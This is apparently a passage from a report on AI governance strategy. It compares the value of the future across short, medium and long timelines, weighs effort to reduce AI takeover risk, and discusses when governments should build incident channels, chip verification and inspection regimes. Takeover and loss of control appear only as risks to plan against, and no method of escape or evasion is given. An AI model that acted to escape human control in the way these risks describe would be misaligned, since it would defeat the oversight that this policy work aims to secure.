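Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more on the medium timeline than on the short one, and 55–90% more than on the long one. The 90% figure depends on an error in the note, which gives Mia's product for 2045 as 0.14, although her inputs multiply to about 0.16. With that correction, the medium timeline is about 75% better than the long one by her figures, not 93%, and about 62% better by Will's.

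Mia's reasoning on power shows where such inputs come from. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 22% in the American case and 50% in the Chinese case, or about 24% in total. For 2045, she thinks a Chinese advantage is 50% likely. The risk from an American advantage falls because the world is better prepared, but the risk from a Chinese one rises by more. Someone who disagrees with her about China will therefore rank long timelines differently.

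Most of the medium timeline's advantage comes from the third and fourth rows. Mia calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure of the fourth row. If both rows are the same on every timeline, the medium timeline is only 4 to 6% better than the short one and 8 to 10% better than the long one. The researchers also assumed that everything else affects the result equally on every timeline. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first. They regard the figures as less important than the general point that *V* matters.

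### One percentage point against 1.5

Forethought gives an example of how to use the estimates. Suppose someone could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline. If the future is worth 50% more on that timeline than on the 2027 timeline, they should prefer to work on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.5 points.

This comparison assumes that the two timelines are equally likely. In general, short timelines are the better choice if the reduction possible there, divided by the reduction possible on medium timelines, is greater than

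(*V* on medium ÷ *V* on short) × (probability of medium ÷ probability of short).

The table gives the reduction a person would need on the short timeline to match one point on the medium timeline.

| Extra value of the future on the medium timeline | Short timeline twice as likely | Equally likely | Medium timeline twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 points | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| 30% | 0.65 points | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
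| 4% | 0.52 points | 1.04 points | 2.08 points |

Doubling the relative probability of a timeline changes how effort should be divided more than moving across the whole range of Forethought's estimates does. New evidence about timelines, such as METR's findings at Anthropic, should therefore affect the division more than further argument about whether the future is worth 30% or 50% more.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately probably meet the condition and should work on short timelines. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because on a short timeline skilled people are scarcer than money and few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars. If the movement's resources keep growing by 10 to 25% a year, they will be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. A slower takeoff would also leave more time to pay for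 human-level AI researchers that people can still control. For work that improves the future without reducing takeover risk, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on timelines of more than ten years, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on those.

Governments need to adjust this advice before applying it to international measures, for two reasons. First, the note appeared when the 2027 deadline was almost two years away. By December 2026 only about one year is left, which is too little for the emergency effort on network taps but enough for a chip register. Second, Forethought gives almost all its weight to the very long-run future. A government also wants to prevent a war or a large cyberattack in the next few years for its own sake, which adds to the case for an incident channel whatever the timeline.

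### Planning for a range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, objects to planning for any single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He thinks this uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI arrives, so a government can't wait for it to be resolved. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient credible date to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt.

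Ord considers a book that takes five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of its value. The same discount applies to a verification system that takes five years. Someone who gives early arrival a 50% chance should halve the system's value, but would still choose it over a quick project worth less than half of the system's value before the discount. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after discounting.

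He thinks governments hedge too little against an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may bet on it too heavily. One reader of *Broad Timelines* disagreed about the second group, arguing that a real hedge would include more work on delaying the arrival, because alignment research is less likely to succeed in the time available. Another reader expected work for short timelines to be useful on longer ones too, and work for long timelines to be useful on shorter ones less often. It is plausible that a chip register or a reporting law designed for short timelines would still be useful on longer ones, but not a moratorium, which may collapse before anyone needs it.

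*Timelines to what*, a post about choosing a career, proposes dividing effort by when people will make the most important decisions about AI instead of when AI reaches some level. It starts from rough figures that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, endorsed in conversation. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem and the situation is easier to predict, and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. It adapts these multipliers from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. The last column below uses milder multipliers, 1.5 and two-thirds.

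| Period | Share of important decisions | With the post's multipliers | With milder multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

The choice of multipliers determines whether the years before 2029 or those after 2036 deserve the most effort, but it matters much less for whether to hurry the verification system. In the timetable for network taps and sensors, an emergency effort has the system ready at the start of 2030, and an ordinary effort at the start of 2034. If decisions are spread evenly within each period and the systems don't decay, then with the post's multipliers the system is ready for 50% of the total after an emergency effort and 27% after an ordinary one. With the milder multipliers, the figures are 69% and 44%. Hurrying gains 23 to 25 percentage points, so people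 who disagree about short timelines could still agree on how much hurrying is worth.

### A forecast about governments from 2022

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, some people who worked on AI governance argued that national policy would matter little if AGI came before 2030. They saw a 70% chance that it would have no strong positive effect. They reasoned that governments are slow and would act only after a large shift in public opinion, which would probably take more than seven years. They recommended working with AI companies instead, and being wary of coordination schemes with many participants. They also thought it might be better not to publicise the danger, since governments that understood how powerful AGI could be might join the race to build it.

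Critics replied that governments would not ignore a technology this important. One pointed to the EU's AI Act, then a draft, which would place obligations on companies that sell general-purpose models.

Four years later, the critics look right about government involvement. The EU can fine makers of general-purpose models, California has a transparency law, several countries have testing institutes, and the American and Chinese presidents have agreed to set up an incident channel. The advice to keep quiet is out of date because its proponents meant it only for a time when governments knew little about AGI.

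But the forecast was about strong measures, such as a rule forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models during training. None of the government measures described earlier goes that far. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves to pause in 2026, the White House document is voluntary, and President Trump opposes global rules that might constrain AI. On the strict reading, the forecast has held so far. It applies only if AGI comes before 2030, so nobody can settle it yet, and governments have up to three years left to prove it wrong.

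The recommendation to work with companies has also held up fairly well, since embedded evaluators began work at Anthropic and OpenAI far sooner than any new law could have required them. However, their access depends on the companies' consent. National policy matters on short timelines mainly because it can make such arrangements mandatory, which is a smaller task than designing a full regulatory system.

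Delaney's division of the field fits this record. He thinks policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, US government policy on nearly all timelines, and policy in China and in middle powers such as Britain mainly on medium and longer ones. A British verification team or a Chinese safety community would therefore be useful mostly in the 2030s, although either could help earlier if an agreement came suddenly.

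### Which problems to leave for later

AI may also make some work much easier to do later. If AI systems will soon be able to do a hundred times as much research on a question as people can do today, research done now adds almost nothing unless people need the answer before then. On this view, governments should focus on decisions they face in the next few years and postpone the rest.

The argument depends on how likely AI help is to arrive in time. It might not if AI becomes good at engineering well before it is good at political judgement, or if one company keeps the best systems to itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and that otherwise it will do none. Research today is then worth about half of what it would be if no AI help were coming. If the chance of help is 90%, it is worth about 10%.

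If each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value, the best division of effort is proportional to these shares. Two equally important questions, one with no prospect of AI help and one with a 50% chance of it, should get effort in a ratio of two to one. If the second question's chance is 90%, the ratio is ten to one. So it makes sense to reduce the work on questions that can wait, but seldom to stop it.

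Several questions about international AI safety can mostly wait, including how to design verification that withstands superintelligent attackers, what laws should govern relations between people and superintelligent systems, and how states should divide resources in space. Early work on them is still useful if it identifies choices that governments will make soon and find hard to reverse, such as the voting rules of a treaty body.

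Other work can't wait for AI because it takes more than research. Network taps have to be made, for example, and laws have to be passed. Ideas can also take time to become acceptable. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union found they could prove they had destroyed bombers by cutting them up and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them from the air. He thinks people reached this idea only after long thought, and only once destroying expensive equipment had become politically possible. He suggests a similar exchange for AI, with each side destroying an equal number of untracked chips. He complains that many people who call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day.

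### What to start now and what to postpone

Governments can safely wait for a warning sign before starting a measure only if the sign comes early enough for them to finish the measure before they need it. Suppose the sign is an AI system that completes a month of research without help, and that it comes a year before takeoff. Governments could wait for it before starting a measure that takes six months, but not one that takes three years. They can often split a slow measure, doing the long preparation now and leaving only a quick final step for later.

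The table applies this to the four families of measures. The division is a judgement based on the lead times in the earlier sections.

| Family | Start now because it is quick | Start now because it is slow | Leave until a sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channels | Name the staff, agree what counts as an incident, and hold drills | Pass laws that make companies report incidents | Automatic alerts between rival governments, until domestic trials show an acceptable rate of false alarms |
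| Verification | Register chips, draft inspection rules, and hold mock inspections | Develop and attack network taps and sensors; add security to new chips | Mass production of taps and sensors, until teams from both sides have tried and failed to defeat them |
| Shared testing | Agree on access to internal models and on private warnings within a day | Train permanent staff in more countries | Detailed tests of abilities no model has yet, until early versions of those abilities appear |
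| Institutions | Enlarge testing institutes and draft a compulsory pause | Prepare an inspectorate and negotiate its legal basis | A general moratorium, until AI passes a set point that states have agreed in advance |

Mass production is the riskiest step to postpone, since making and installing the devices takes about a year even in an emergency. If talks on limits begin before the attacks on the prototypes are finished, governments may have to order the devices anyway. A moratorium needs an even earlier start on everything except the final decision, because the inspectors who enforce it must be ready when AI passes the set threshold.

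Different people can work on different columns. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord recommends that individuals specialise while the field covers the range of dates. Diplomats and lawyers could settle the incident channel's rules in 2027 without taking any of the 15 verification engineers away from network taps. Funders could pay to train more engineers, most of whom would start to contribute around 2030. This follows Forethought's advice to put experienced people on the near deadline and money into the later ones.

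The engineers face the hardest choice. In 2027 they could help inspectors use existing equipment for a crude agreement, or they could keep developing devices that won't be ready before 2030. If half of them spent a year on the crude version, and the remaining research went at half speed, the devices would be about six months late. With the post's multipliers, a six-month delay in the emergency timetable means the devices would miss about 3% of the total weight of important decisions, whereas 44% of that weight falls before 2029. The crude version would be worth the delay if it raised the chance of a successful agreement before 2029 by even a fifteenth as much as the finished devices would raise it later. But crude inspections need the other side's consent, so most of the engineers should probably keep working on the devices until a government with leading AI companies agrees to let inspectors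 in.
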